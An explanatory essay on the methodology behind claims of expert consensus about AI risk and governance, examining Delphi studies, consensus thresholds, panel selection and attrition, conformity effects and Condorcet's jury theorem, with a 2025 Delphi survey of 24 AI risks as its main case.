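# What Expert Consensus Can and Cannot Establish About AI Risk and Governance

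## What "expert consensus" means in debates about AI

Expert consensus is general agreement on a stated claim within a defined group of experts. In debates about artificial intelligence, governments, companies and campaign groups often cite surveys, panel reports and open letters to show that "experts agree" about AI's dangers or about what to do. To assess such an appeal to consensus, a reader needs to know which experts agree, how many of them, on which claim, and what their agreement is meant to establish, which speakers rarely state.

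The claim "experts agree that powerful AI models should be audited by outsiders before release" can be used to make three different points. In such an audit, people who do not work for the developer examine the model and the developer's safety practices. Surveys of people in the field show wide support for the idea. A speaker who cites that support may mean that audits would reduce harm, and that the experts' agreement is a reason to believe so. The speaker may only be reporting that this group favours audits, or may be arguing that the experts' agreement entitles government to require them.

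### Three uses of the same agreement

Agreement among experts supports a claim to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. Suppose a panel of experts agrees that audits reduce the harm AI models cause. An opponent could dispute the claim directly, for instance by showing that audited models cause as much harm as comparable unaudited ones, or could dispute whether the panel's agreement is good evidence for it. If every panel member formed a view from the same two papers, they would probably have agreed whether or not the papers were right. The panel would lack independence, which is the degree to which experts' errors do not share a common source, such as the same data, teachers, funders or arguments. Audits might still work, but the panel's agreement would add little to the evidence in the two papers.

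Some definitions of consensus require evidence as well as agreement. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts in a scientific field that rests on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. Under that definition, a poll in which 95% of experts endorsed audits would not be enough to establish scientific consensus. Someone would also have to show what evidence those experts relied on.

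Agreement can also measure shared judgment, meaning what the members of a panel think, whether or not they are right. Evidence about the respondents can refute a report of this kind, but a failed audit cannot. For example, one respondent may have taken "audit" to mean a week of testing through the public interface while another took it to mean full access to the training records, so that they ticked the same box for different proposals. Or the experts who ignored the invitation may have been mostly opposed. This second problem matters when a speaker generalizes from "these respondents" to "AI experts", because doing so assumes that there is no large selection effect, a difference between the panel and the wider expert population caused by how people came to be on the panel or in the field.

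The political use concerns legitimacy, the right of a person or body to make decisions that bind others. Experts can be correct without having this right. A company that has to delay a product could accept everything the experts believe about audits and still ask who gave them the right to decide. The political claim fails if the experts have no mandate and their agreement does not create one. If a legislature passed a law letting a board of specialists order audits, the board's authority would come from the law, and the board would have that authority even when its members disagreed.

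Bommasani's use of the word "legitimate" can mislead. He applies it to a process for forming consensus when the participants are scientists and other scientists can easily join. That is a sensible test of whether a group can speak for a science, but it does not test whether the group has the right to bind anyone outside it.

The word "should" adds a further complication. A person can believe that audits reduce harm and still oppose making them compulsory, because audits delay useful products or because small developers could not afford them. How much delay a given reduction in harm justifies is a value judgment, meaning a judgment about what is good, fair or tolerable, and further facts alone cannot settle it. So even very good evidence that audits work would support only part of the original sentence.

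### Why AI debates turn to experts

People do not usually poll engineers on whether a bridge will hold, since the engineers can calculate the load. Dalkey's *Delphi* (1967), written at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, drew a rough line between solid knowledge and opinion. The practical sign of opinion, he wrote, is that several equally competent people are likely to give different answers. But he added that "uniformity of response does not guarantee the solidity of that response". He thought long-range forecasts of technology contained an especially large share of opinion.

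AI policy fits that description well. Nobody has a long run of audited and unaudited models to compare, and the worst outcomes people fear have never happened. The technology also changes faster than evidence about it accumulates. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) connects this to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1982: the risks of a technology are hard to foresee until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to regulate. Where the possible harm is severe, waiting for a track record may mean waiting until the harm has happened, so a policymaker who has to act sooner will want to ask somebody for advice.

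Experts are harder to identify in AI than in medicine or aviation, where training and licences define the profession. A researcher who trains AI models knows a great deal about improving them, but may not be able to forecast their effect on society or tell whether a regulator has the staff to enforce a rule. Bommasani looks to the scientists who attend NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024. Ojanen and colleagues instead recruited from universities, think tanks, industry and European Union institutions, and counted either relevant publications or a job in a relevant unit of the European Commission as evidence of expertise. Both choices are defensible, but they select very different groups, and a claim could have consensus in one group without having it in the other.

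### Five ways of producing agreement

The methods behind claims of consensus about AI ask quite different things of the people who take part.

- A one-off survey asks participants to answer fixed questions once, without seeing anyone else's answers. The organisers then count.
- A Delphi study is a survey in several anonymous rounds. Panellists see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own, so they have to give the subject repeated attention. One such study on AI had 272 experts.
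- An aggregated forecast asks each participant for a probability or a date, which the organisers combine, often by taking the median. Some projects also recruit superforecasters, people chosen for a record of accurate predictions and not for knowledge of the subject.
- A negotiated scientific report asks its authors to read the research and argue over a text until they can all put their names to it, or to record where they could not agree.
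- A signed statement asks people to accept or refuse wording that somebody else has written.

Surveys and forecasts mostly measure existing agreement. Delphi studies and negotiated reports can create agreement, because participants respond to one another. A signed statement lists people who already agree with it, but does not measure the views of the rest of the field. Someone who did not sign may oppose the statement, dislike one phrase, or never have seen it.

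The usual model for a negotiated report is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the United Nations set up in 1988. As Bommasani describes it, governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects the authors, who meet repeatedly and look for reasoned agreement without voting. Where they cannot agree, they use standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods and may set out rival interpretations. The nearest equivalent for AI is the international scientific report on AI safety, which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but it mainly gathers and summarises evidence, including evidence of existing agreement. Bommasani, writing before the United Nations created its own scientific panel on AI, knew of no established process for forming scientific consensus on AI policy.

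### The Delphi procedure

The Delphi method began in the early 1950s, when RAND started a study for the US Air Force on the use of expert opinion. According to *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), RAND asked experts to take the viewpoint of a Soviet planner, choose the best American industrial targets to bomb, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. The alternative was expensive data collection and computer models almost too large for the machines of the day, and those models would still have depended on guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy.

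According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. The seven members' first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and their final ones from 167 to 360, so a hundredfold disagreement shrank to roughly a twofold one. Nobody could check the result, and the narrowing by itself shows only that the members had come to think more alike.

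The work stayed secret for about a decade, until Dalkey and Helmer (1963) published an account of it in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. They gave its aim as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Civilian interest came mainly from a 1964 RAND report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer. Panellists for that report proposed future developments in fields such as automation and space, then estimated the year by which each had a 50% chance of happening.

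Dalkey sets out a typical exercise. With an invented question about audits, it would go like this:

1. The organisers send every panellist the same questionnaire, and the panellists answer separately. The question might be what percentage of serious flaws an outside audit would catch.
2. The organisers summarise the answers by the median, which has half the answers on either side of it, and by the interquartile range, which spans the middle half. Suppose the median is 40% and the range is 25% to 60%.
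3. They send this summary back and invite everyone to reconsider.
4. In later rounds they ask panellists who are still far from the median to explain themselves. Someone who answered 90% might know of a testing technique that the others had overlooked.
5. They circulate those reasons without names, collect counter-arguments, send these round as well and ask for new estimates.
6. They report the final median and whatever spread remains.

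The number of rounds varies. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a version with four questionnaires.

Each feature of the Delphi method addresses a known fault of committees. Dalkey cites studies in which the most talkative member largely determined the group's opinion, and influence did not correlate significantly with competence. Anonymity is meant to reduce that member's influence. Controlled feedback filters out irrelevant talk. Reporting a median reduces the pressure to conform, because the group can have an answer without anyone giving up their own. Dalkey did not particularly try to reach unanimity, and he regarded a spread of opinion in the last round as normal. The "consensus" of the early Delphi studies was therefore a summary of the group's answers, which a panel could produce while its members still disagreed. Many later studies apply a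 consensus threshold, a rule for deciding whether a set of answers counts as consensus.

RAND tested whether the procedure makes answers more accurate or only more alike, using almanac-type questions whose answers the researchers could look up. Opinions usually converged, and the median moved towards the right figure more often than not. But in one experiment Dalkey reports, 23 people received feedback between rounds while 11 others were only asked to think again. For all but two of the twenty questions, the two groups converged by a similar amount, and the people who had no feedback were just as accurate. Much of the benefit seems to have come from having a second try. In another experiment, with ten graduate students, anonymous questionnaires did at least as well as structured discussion, although Dalkey had expected discussion to do better. The questionnaire answers were also better in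 the second round than in the fourth, which suggests that extra rounds do not reliably improve accuracy.

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reported from a larger set of experiments that anonymous feedback usually improved accuracy and that face-to-face discussion usually reduced it. These results support the method, but the experiments used questions with answers in a reference book, so they are weak evidence that a panel can forecast a technology with little history. In *Delphi Assessment*, Dalkey's RAND colleague Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi against the standards of social experiments and test design and concluded that it was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

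### The Policy Delphi

Murray Turoff thought that agreement was the wrong thing to look for on some questions. He introduced a variant of the Delphi method, the Policy Delphi, in 1969 and reported on it in 1970. In a chapter of the book he edited with Harold Linstone, he explains that it is meant to bring out the strongest opposing views on a policy question. On such a question, he writes, there are "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". An analyst can estimate what one option would do, but if the estimate settled the question to everyone's satisfaction, the question would no longer be one of policy.

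Turoff also thought that decision-makers want to see all the options with the evidence for each, rather than have a group make the decision for them. He pictured ten to fifty people completing a Policy Delphi before a smaller committee met, so that the committee could start from a clear statement of the rival positions. He thought large committees had too little time for a full exchange, and that junior members would not argue for anything until they had cleared it with their superiors.

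A Policy Delphi has six phases. The organisers formulate the issue and set out the options. Panellists take initial positions, explain why they disagree, weigh one another's reasons and then evaluate the options again. They rate each option separately for qualities such as desirability and feasibility. Turoff wanted the design to reveal whether people disagreed because they lacked information or because their interests differed. For example, two panellists may both vote against audits, one because they doubt that auditors would find anything, and the other because they think the delay would do too much harm, even though they expect auditors to find plenty. A successful trial of auditing might persuade the first panellist but would give the second no reason to change their vote.

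Ojanen and colleagues applied the method to European AI governance in 2024. They invited 203 people, of whom 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. The panellists rated probability and desirability separately. Their ratings showed that they liked some policies, such as greater citizen participation, but thought them unlikely to happen, which an ordinary question about support would not have revealed.

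The researchers also reported a consensus that the durability of AI regulation will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on the technical details or scope of the law. A Policy Delphi can find agreement even though it does not aim for it, but this one did not bring a single panel to a common view over successive rounds. The second questionnaire consisted mostly of new questions, and the organisers shared only general findings from the first and let newcomers join. Twelve of the 29 participants answered both rounds.

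## What a panel's agreement measures

A panel's agreement depends on how it is measured. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes its method in enough detail to show how. The researchers asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. The experts estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be over five years, and rated how exposed various groups and industries were and how responsible each group was for dealing with each risk.

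The study's findings depended in part on whom the researchers counted as experts, how they reached them, how they worded the questions, and how much agreement they required before calling it consensus. Changing any of these choices to an equally reasonable alternative could have produced a different finding from the same field.

### Who the 272 experts were

The researchers sought people with substantial knowledge, professional experience or research contributions related to the harms of AI. To qualify, a panellist needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. All but three of the 272 panellists had the required job experience. The panel therefore consists of people who work on AI risk, and their agreement does not show how economists, or AI engineers in general, would have answered.

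The team recruited panellists through four channels. It emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a public form for self-nomination, and approached others through professional networks. It could track responses only for the first two channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. Up to 109 panellists came through the other two, and nobody knows how many people saw those invitations and ignored them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried about AI than experts in general.

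The paper lists an employer for 227 panellists. Of these, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and nine at a frontier AI company. Of the 211 panellists whose region it lists, 79% were in North America or Europe.

The panellists then sorted themselves a second time by rating only the risks on which they claimed relevant knowledge. The study therefore consists of 24 overlapping panels, ranging from 34 raters for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The average panellist claimed knowledge of about eight risks. This keeps a specialist in privacy from guessing about bioweapons, but it also means that a ranking of the risks compares the answers of partly different people. If specialists in one risk tend to be gloomier than specialists in another, their risk will rank higher for that reason alone.

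### The headline probabilities

Each expert estimated severity by spreading 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures aimed at AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address those risks.

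Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% average probability of catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at or above 5%. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm, and "competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems.

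| Risk | Panellists claiming expertise | Average probability of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
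| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | between 5% and 10% |

The intervals come from bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the panel's answers and measuring how much the average varies. They indicate roughly where the average would have fallen if the researchers had asked different people recruited in the same way. They do not give a range for the true chance of catastrophe, and they cannot correct for a panel whose views lean one way.

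False information is one of the 18 risks in the headline count, but its interval extends to both sides of 10%, so even the panel's average could be above or below that level. Saeri and colleagues treat 10% as a convenient reference level and warn that small changes to the definitions of severity could move a risk across it. Readers also cannot add the 18 figures together, because the same event could count under several headings and the study did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was.

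The paper also says that its averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The first takeaway on the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, omits this caution. It says that 18 of the 24 risk domains "carry" a probability of catastrophe of at least 10%, which is a claim about the world, although the sentence below it reports the experts' judgments.

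### An average can describe nobody

Suppose three panels of 20 experts each estimate the chance of some catastrophe.

- On the first panel, all 20 say 21%.
- On the second, ten say 1% and ten say 41%.
- On the third, sixteen say 5% and four say 85%.

The average is 21% for each panel. It describes every member of the first panel, but nobody on the second gave an estimate within 19 points of it. On the third, four members' high estimates raise the average to more than four times the typical member's estimate. A minister who hears only that "experts put the risk at 21%" cannot tell which kind of panel gave the advice.

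Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The experts disagreed more about risks with no historical record on which to base an estimate, such as dangerous capabilities and power centralization, than about risks like cybercrime. The researchers did not apply a consensus test to these probabilities because the usual thresholds are not designed for distributions. The study's most quotable numbers are therefore averages of opinions, and it would be a mistake to cite them as a consensus.

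Averaging over the whole severity scale also hides differences in how likely the experts thought a catastrophe was. The panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and false information 12.8%, yet their average scores were almost equal, at 3.49 and 3.44 out of 5. The experts expected false information to do a good deal of harm below the catastrophic level. Which ranking a policymaker should use depends on whether the worst case or the expected case matters more to the decision.

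MIT's *Delphi findings*, another page of the project's website, could mislead readers in a different way. It describes the bars in one chart as showing "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", but the experts spread their points over all five levels rather than choosing one. A reader who took the description literally would conclude that about one expert in five expects a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and the others do not. The bar would be the same if every expert gave catastrophe a 21.5% chance and none thought it the likely outcome.

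### What the wording left open

Experts can mean different things when they say AI caused a given amount of harm. Suppose that online fraud costs the world $150 billion in a year, and criminals used AI in most cases. One expert might count the whole sum, while another might count only the losses that would not have happened without AI. They could agree on every fact about the fraud and still give very different estimates.

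One panellist raised this problem in a written comment, asking whether the survey was about absolute harm or "a causal contrast with some non-AI status quo". A reader who commented on an online summary by the study's co-author Peter Slattery (Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*) raised a similar problem and asked how much the probabilities would change if the questions had covered all sources of risk and not just AI. If they would hardly change, the panel may have been estimating how dangerous the next five years will be, with AI involved in most of the harm because it is becoming involved in most things. The study has no comparison question that would settle this.

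The researchers deliberately kept the mitigation scenario vague, describing it in one sentence, because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would steer the answers. They concede that experts may have imagined different packages of policies. The fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities is therefore the average expected effect of an unknown mix of measures. It is some evidence that the panel thinks the risk can be reduced, but it does not help a government choose which measures to adopt.

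The question about responsibility combined three ideas: whether a group ought to act, whether it is able to, and whether it contributes to the harm. Two panellists who both gave governments the top rating would count as agreeing, even if one thought protecting the public is a government's duty and the other thought only governments have the power to do it.

The wording clearly failed for one of the 24 risks, which concerned the welfare of AI systems. The severity scale described only harms to people, property, institutions and the environment. Panellists commented that they did not know how to apply it, and some were unsure whether the victims were meant to be AI systems or humans. The researchers left this risk out of their charts. Panellists' comments are a good safeguard, but they only reveal problems that somebody on the panel has noticed.

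The number of ratings requested may also affect what each one means. For each risk, the survey asked for ratings of seven groups' vulnerability, the same groups' responsibility and 14 industries' vulnerability, as well as the two sets of probabilities. Someone who answered everything for eight risks would have given more than 220 ratings. Sackman timed himself on a 207-item Delphi questionnaire and took 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds an item. He told the organiser that he had no confidence in such "free-association judgments". Saeri and colleagues' panellists had three rounds and could write out their reasons, so they may well have taken more care, but it would be a mistake to assume that each number came from a separate analysis.

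### How much agreement counts as consensus

No standard rule sets how much agreement counts as consensus, and the researchers who run a study decide for themselves. Linstone and Turoff called the design and use of Delphi "more of an art than a science". Almost half a century later, Drumm, Bradley and Moriarty (2021) still used the phrase in the title of a critical analysis, *'More of an art than a science'?*.

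The panel in Ojanen and colleagues answered on five-point scales. The researchers added together the shares of panelists who chose either of the two answers at the same end of the scale, such as 4 and 5. They called a combined share above 80% high consensus, above 70% medium and above 60% low.

Saeri and colleagues also used five-point scales for vulnerability and responsibility, but they set two conditions. According to their methods section, at least 90% of the ratings had to lie within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to be exactly on it. Their supplement gives the second figure as more than 50%, and their chart captions include only the first condition.

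Suppose 25 experts rate how responsible AI developers are for some harm. Ten answer 5, eleven answer 4 and four answer 3, so the median is 4 and every rating is within one point of it. Ojanen and colleagues would report high consensus because 84% of the experts answered 4 or 5. The same answers would be a consensus under the rule in Saeri and colleagues' captions, but not under the rule in their methods section, because only 44% are exactly on the median.

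The next table applies all the rules to this panel and to three others.

| The 25 ratings | Ojanen and colleagues: over 80% at one end | Saeri and colleagues, captions: 90% within one point of the median | Supplement: also over 50% on the median | Methods: also over 60% on the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 5s, eleven 4s, four 3s | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Seven 5s, fourteen 4s, four 3s | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
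| Five 4s, sixteen 3s, four 2s | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Twenty-two 5s, three 1s | Yes | No | No | No |

The two studies' rules measure different things, so neither study is stricter than the other. Ojanen and colleagues check whether people come down on the same side, while Saeri and colleagues check whether their ratings are close together, anywhere on the scale. The third panel agrees closely that developers are moderately responsible, which Ojanen and colleagues' rule cannot detect. On the fourth panel, 22 of 25 people give the highest possible rating and three give the lowest. A government deciding whether it has broad support might reasonably call that consensus, but someone worried about what the three dissenters know would not.

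In a small panel, one person's answer can change the consensus label. If 17 of the 22 first-round respondents in Ojanen and colleagues' study are on the same side, the share is 77% and the consensus is medium, but one more respondent on that side raises the share to 82% and the consensus to high. A reader who has the full distribution of answers can ignore the label, so a study that publishes the distribution is more useful than one that only reports how many items reached consensus.

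### Where the panel agreed

The panel broadly agreed on who is vulnerable. Median vulnerability ratings for AI users and members of the public affected by AI were 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. The panel also agreed that the companies supplying computing power and data are only minimally vulnerable to most risks. For responsibility, the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern AI received medians of 4 or 5 for most risks, while the medians for users and the public never exceeded "moderate".

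The panel reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median vulnerability rating was 5, the top of the scale, but in only 14% of cases where it was 3, the middle. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree on who is highly vulnerable but differ over intermediate cases.

Part of this pattern may be arithmetic. If the median is 5 on a scale that stops at 5, more than half the panel must have answered 5. The condition in the supplement is then met automatically, and the stricter one in the methods section almost automatically. A median of 3 guarantees neither. If eight people answer 2, nine answer 3 and eight answer 4, everybody is within a point of the median but only 36% are on it, so the panel fails. The scale's upper limit also hides disagreement among people who would have answered higher than 5 if they could.

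The 14% figure can therefore mean two things. If the researchers calculated it with the rule in their methods section, many of the panels that failed could be like the one just described, whose members gave similar ratings. If they used the looser rule in the captions, more than a tenth of the raters chose 1 or 5 in 86% of these cases, which would be a real split. The finding that users are highly vulnerable holds under either rule, but the finding that experts disagree about the middle is harder to interpret.

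The panellists agreed about exposure but not about priorities. The survey asked them to pick up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most, this time without restricting them to their own specialities. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of panellists, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each would have got about 12.5%, so the panel did share some concerns. But the researchers describe the result as "dispersion rather than consensus".

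The two ways of asking also produced different rankings. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the panel's concerns but twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more salient, or may care about things that the severity scale missed. Both explanations are plausible, but the first would be a reason to trust the specialists' ratings and the second a reason to trust the general vote.

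### Who is left by the last round

Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. That is respectable for such a long survey, but losing 58 people could still affect the result. If the people who disagree drop out, consensus can rise between rounds without anyone changing their mind.

The fourth panel in the table shows that losing one dissenter can be enough to produce consensus. The panel gave twenty-two 5s and three 1s, so 88% of its ratings are within a point of the median, just short of the 90% that Saeri and colleagues require. If one of the three dissenters stops answering and the researchers drop that person's rating, the share rises to 22 out of 24, or 92%, which meets the threshold.

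Researchers can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of people who left with those of people who stayed. Knowing how many left is not enough. The Policy Delphi by Ojanen and colleagues lost ten of its 22 first-round respondents, a much larger share, and replaced some of them with newcomers. The team saw no systematic difference between the ratings of returning and new respondents. That is mildly reassuring about the newcomers, but it doesn't show whether the ten who left differed from those who stayed.

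### Whether more rounds make a panel more accurate

In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) found that the spread of a panel's answers generally kept narrowing from one round to the next. *The Delphi Technique* (1986) reports a six-round experiment in which groups' answers became stable after the fourth round. Dalkey did not aim for unanimity, but Hsu and Sandford, in *The Delphi Technique*, describe convergence as the aim of the process.

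When panellists in a Delphi study converge, they may have learned something from one another, or they may have moved towards the group's answer simply because it was the group's answer. An ordinary Delphi study cannot separate these explanations, but researchers can test them by giving panellists false information about what the group thinks.

Cyphert and Gant (1971) studied goals for the school of education at the University of Virginia. They took a goal that participants had rated low and told them that the group had rated it high. In the next round, participants rated it above average. No new argument for the goal had appeared, so the false report is the most likely reason for the change.

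Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer describe a similar experiment in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's book, in which people attending a class weighed goals for an imaginary transport project. They proposed 77 objectives, which the organisers grouped under nine goals such as safety, low cost and protecting the environment. The participants then rated the importance of each goal on a nine-point scale in four rounds, three of them within a single two-hour session. After each round they saw how the group's ratings were distributed, and anyone far from the average had to explain why briefly in writing. The organisers altered the feedback at one stage and used the resulting shifts of opinion to measure how strongly feedback influences people.

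It can be reasonable to move towards a false report, because a person who believes that twenty competent colleagues rate a goal highly has some reason to reconsider. But the final agreement then partly reflects what the organisers sent out, and an error in the feedback could have produced agreement just as easily. Both experiments also concerned goals, which have no correct answer. An engineer who had calculated a load would presumably be less likely to change the answer.

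Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer proposed ending a Delphi study when the distribution of answers stops changing, whether or not the panellists agree. A panel that had settled into two camps would count as finished, and its report would show both camps. Under a rule that requires consensus, the organisers would have to either keep going until one camp gave in or declare the exercise a failure.

Sackman went further and called Delphi consensus "specious". He argued that showing panellists the median in effect tells them the correct answer, because they know the organisers will publish it as the panel's best estimate. Holdouts face the same questions again, and by the third or fourth round even stubborn people may yield to avoid answering them once more. He also objected that adding the group's answer to a question changes the question, so comparing the spread between rounds compares answers to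 different questions.

His main analogy was an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. Sherif put people in a completely dark room with a single point of light and asked how far it moved. The light was fixed but seemed to drift because the eye had nothing to compare it with. People tested alone gave widely differing estimates, but when people in groups of two or three heard one another's answers, their estimates soon converged.

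The comparison shows that people can converge when there is nothing to learn. It is weaker evidence that this happens in a typical Delphi, because Sherif's subjects had no information to exchange, while experts on AI have a great deal. Some questions about AI probably resemble the dark room more than others. Experts can point to past incidents and known losses when they assess cyberattacks, but they have much less to go on when they judge whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own by 2030, so the group's answer is likely to influence them more.

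Studies that score panels against known outcomes are more favourable than Sackman was, though their results vary. In his day, Delphi's supporters most often cited a 1966 dissertation by Campbell, in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators. The Delphi groups did better than groups that met in person. Sackman replied that the in-person groups had no leader and a fixed timetable, which would handicap any committee, and that Campbell never checked whether extending past trends would have done as well. He also cited a 1970 study by Farquhar, in which groups estimating a complex software task did substantially better face to face.

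Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi panels in 1999 and again in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001). By their count, the panels were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one, and tied in two. This is fairly good evidence that the procedure can help. But these studies mostly used questions that somebody could soon check, often with students as the experts, and those conditions are quite different from those of a five-year forecast about AI.

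A later experiment, *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts or does it simply induce consensus amongst judgmental forecasters?* (Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues, 2011), examined why panellists change their forecasts and found that the majority's opinion was the strongest influence. Following the majority improves accuracy when the majority is closer to the truth, which may often be the case, but reduces it when one panellist knows something the others do not. One of the original reasons for circulating panellists' arguments was to catch such cases.

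Defenders of the method answer that anonymity and the exchange of reasons make deference less likely than in a meeting. Saeri and colleagues say that the process reduces conformity and the influence of status, and that it removes disagreements that arose only because people understood a definition differently. Comments were anonymous, so their panellists could defer to a famous professor only if they could tell which comments were the professor's. Panellists also saw histograms of the group's ratings, which show splits that a median would hide, and could read one another's comments in full.

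Some panellists clearly did not defer. One wrote that other experts were overlooking how often users deliberately prompt AI systems to produce toxic content. Another argued at length against holding developers more responsible than users for discrimination, comparing a developer to a knife manufacturer. The researchers chose the published comments partly for variety, so these examples show that some dissent survived, but not how much.

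Anonymity removes the pressure that comes from a person's reputation, but panellists can still feel pressure to agree with the majority. The feedback also included AI-written summaries of the comments. In the supplement's example, on AI systems pursuing their own goals, panellists read that under pragmatic mitigations "skepticism dominates", meaning doubt that the mitigations would be enough. The summary then describes the opposing view, but panellists learn where the majority stands before they read any arguments.

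Another design choice probably worked against convergence. In later rounds the survey filled in each panellist's earlier answers, which they could leave unchanged. This weakens Sackman's complaint about holdouts, since keeping an unusual answer took no effort. But panellists may also have left answers unchanged without looking at the questions again, so a rating that stays the same over three rounds is weaker evidence of a considered view than it appears.

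Knowing how far the panel's ratings moved would help to decide between these possibilities, but the paper and its supplement report the final ratings without comparing them with those from the first round. The supplement's examples of feedback cover vulnerability in both later rounds but severity only in the third, so panellists may have had only one chance to revise the headline probabilities. Saeri and colleagues say they have made all their data public, so someone could calculate how much of the agreement on users' vulnerability already existed in September 2025, before any panellist had seen another's answer. The more agreement there was then, the less Sackman's criticism would apply to that finding.

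## When agreement is evidence that a claim is true

People who cite a panel as evidence for a claim rely on an argument that they seldom spell out:

1. Each expert is more likely to be right than wrong about the claim.
2. The experts' errors are independent.
3. The experts agree.
4. So the claim is probably true.

A well-run survey can establish that the experts agree, but not that they are reliable on this question or that their errors are independent.

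### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how much a majority vote can improve on individual judgment. His jury theorem assumes that judges choose between two answers, one of them correct, that they vote independently, and that each has the same probability of choosing correctly. If that probability is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single judge, and its probability of being right approaches one as judges are added. If the probability is below one half, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

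For an odd number n of judges who are each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. With 51 judges, at least 26 have to be right. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the figure is about 7%, and the panel's verdict is good evidence for the opposite answer.

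Misleading evidence can make a whole profession less likely than a coin toss to be right on a particular question. Until the 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, but a bacterium causes a large share of them. The same doctors were right about many other diseases. A good record in a field doesn't guarantee reliability on the question asked, which is what matters. An engineer who has trained dozens of AI models may do much better than a coin toss at predicting whether a larger model will write better code, but have no such advantage in predicting whether governments will race to deploy it.

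How strongly a group's vote supports a claim depends on the margin. When each judge is right 60% of the time, each vote for the claim multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against divides them by the same amount. A 26 to 25 split is therefore equivalent to a single vote for the claim, and moves someone who started at even odds to 60% confidence. A 31 to 20 split, which is typical for such judges, multiplies the odds by 1.5 eleven times and moves the same person to almost 99%.

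Judges like these would almost never be nearly unanimous, because the chance that 48 or more of the 51 would be right is about one in 30 million. So when 94% of a panel agree, either the question was much easier than assumed in the model or something made the members answer alike.

### Experts who make the same mistakes

The usual measure of how far experts share errors is the correlation between their errors, r. It is 0 when one expert's error does not help predict another's, and 1 when all the errors are identical.

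The average of n independent estimates, each with variance v, has variance v/n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average rises to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An independent panel with the same variance would have

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

members. This is the effective number of judges.

| Panel size | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 51 | 51 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
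| 272 | 272 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

If the errors of the 272 experts in Saeri and colleagues' panel had a correlation (r) of 0.1, the panel would count as about ten independent experts. At a correlation of 0.3, it would count as about three. Averaging cancels the errors that experts make separately but not the ones they share, so the effective number of independent experts never exceeds 1/r, however large the panel. Doubling the panel to 544 at r = 0.1 would raise the effective number from 9.7 to 9.8. Twenty people with a correlation of 0.02 would count as about 14, so a small panel from unconnected fields can provide better evidence than a large one from a single community.

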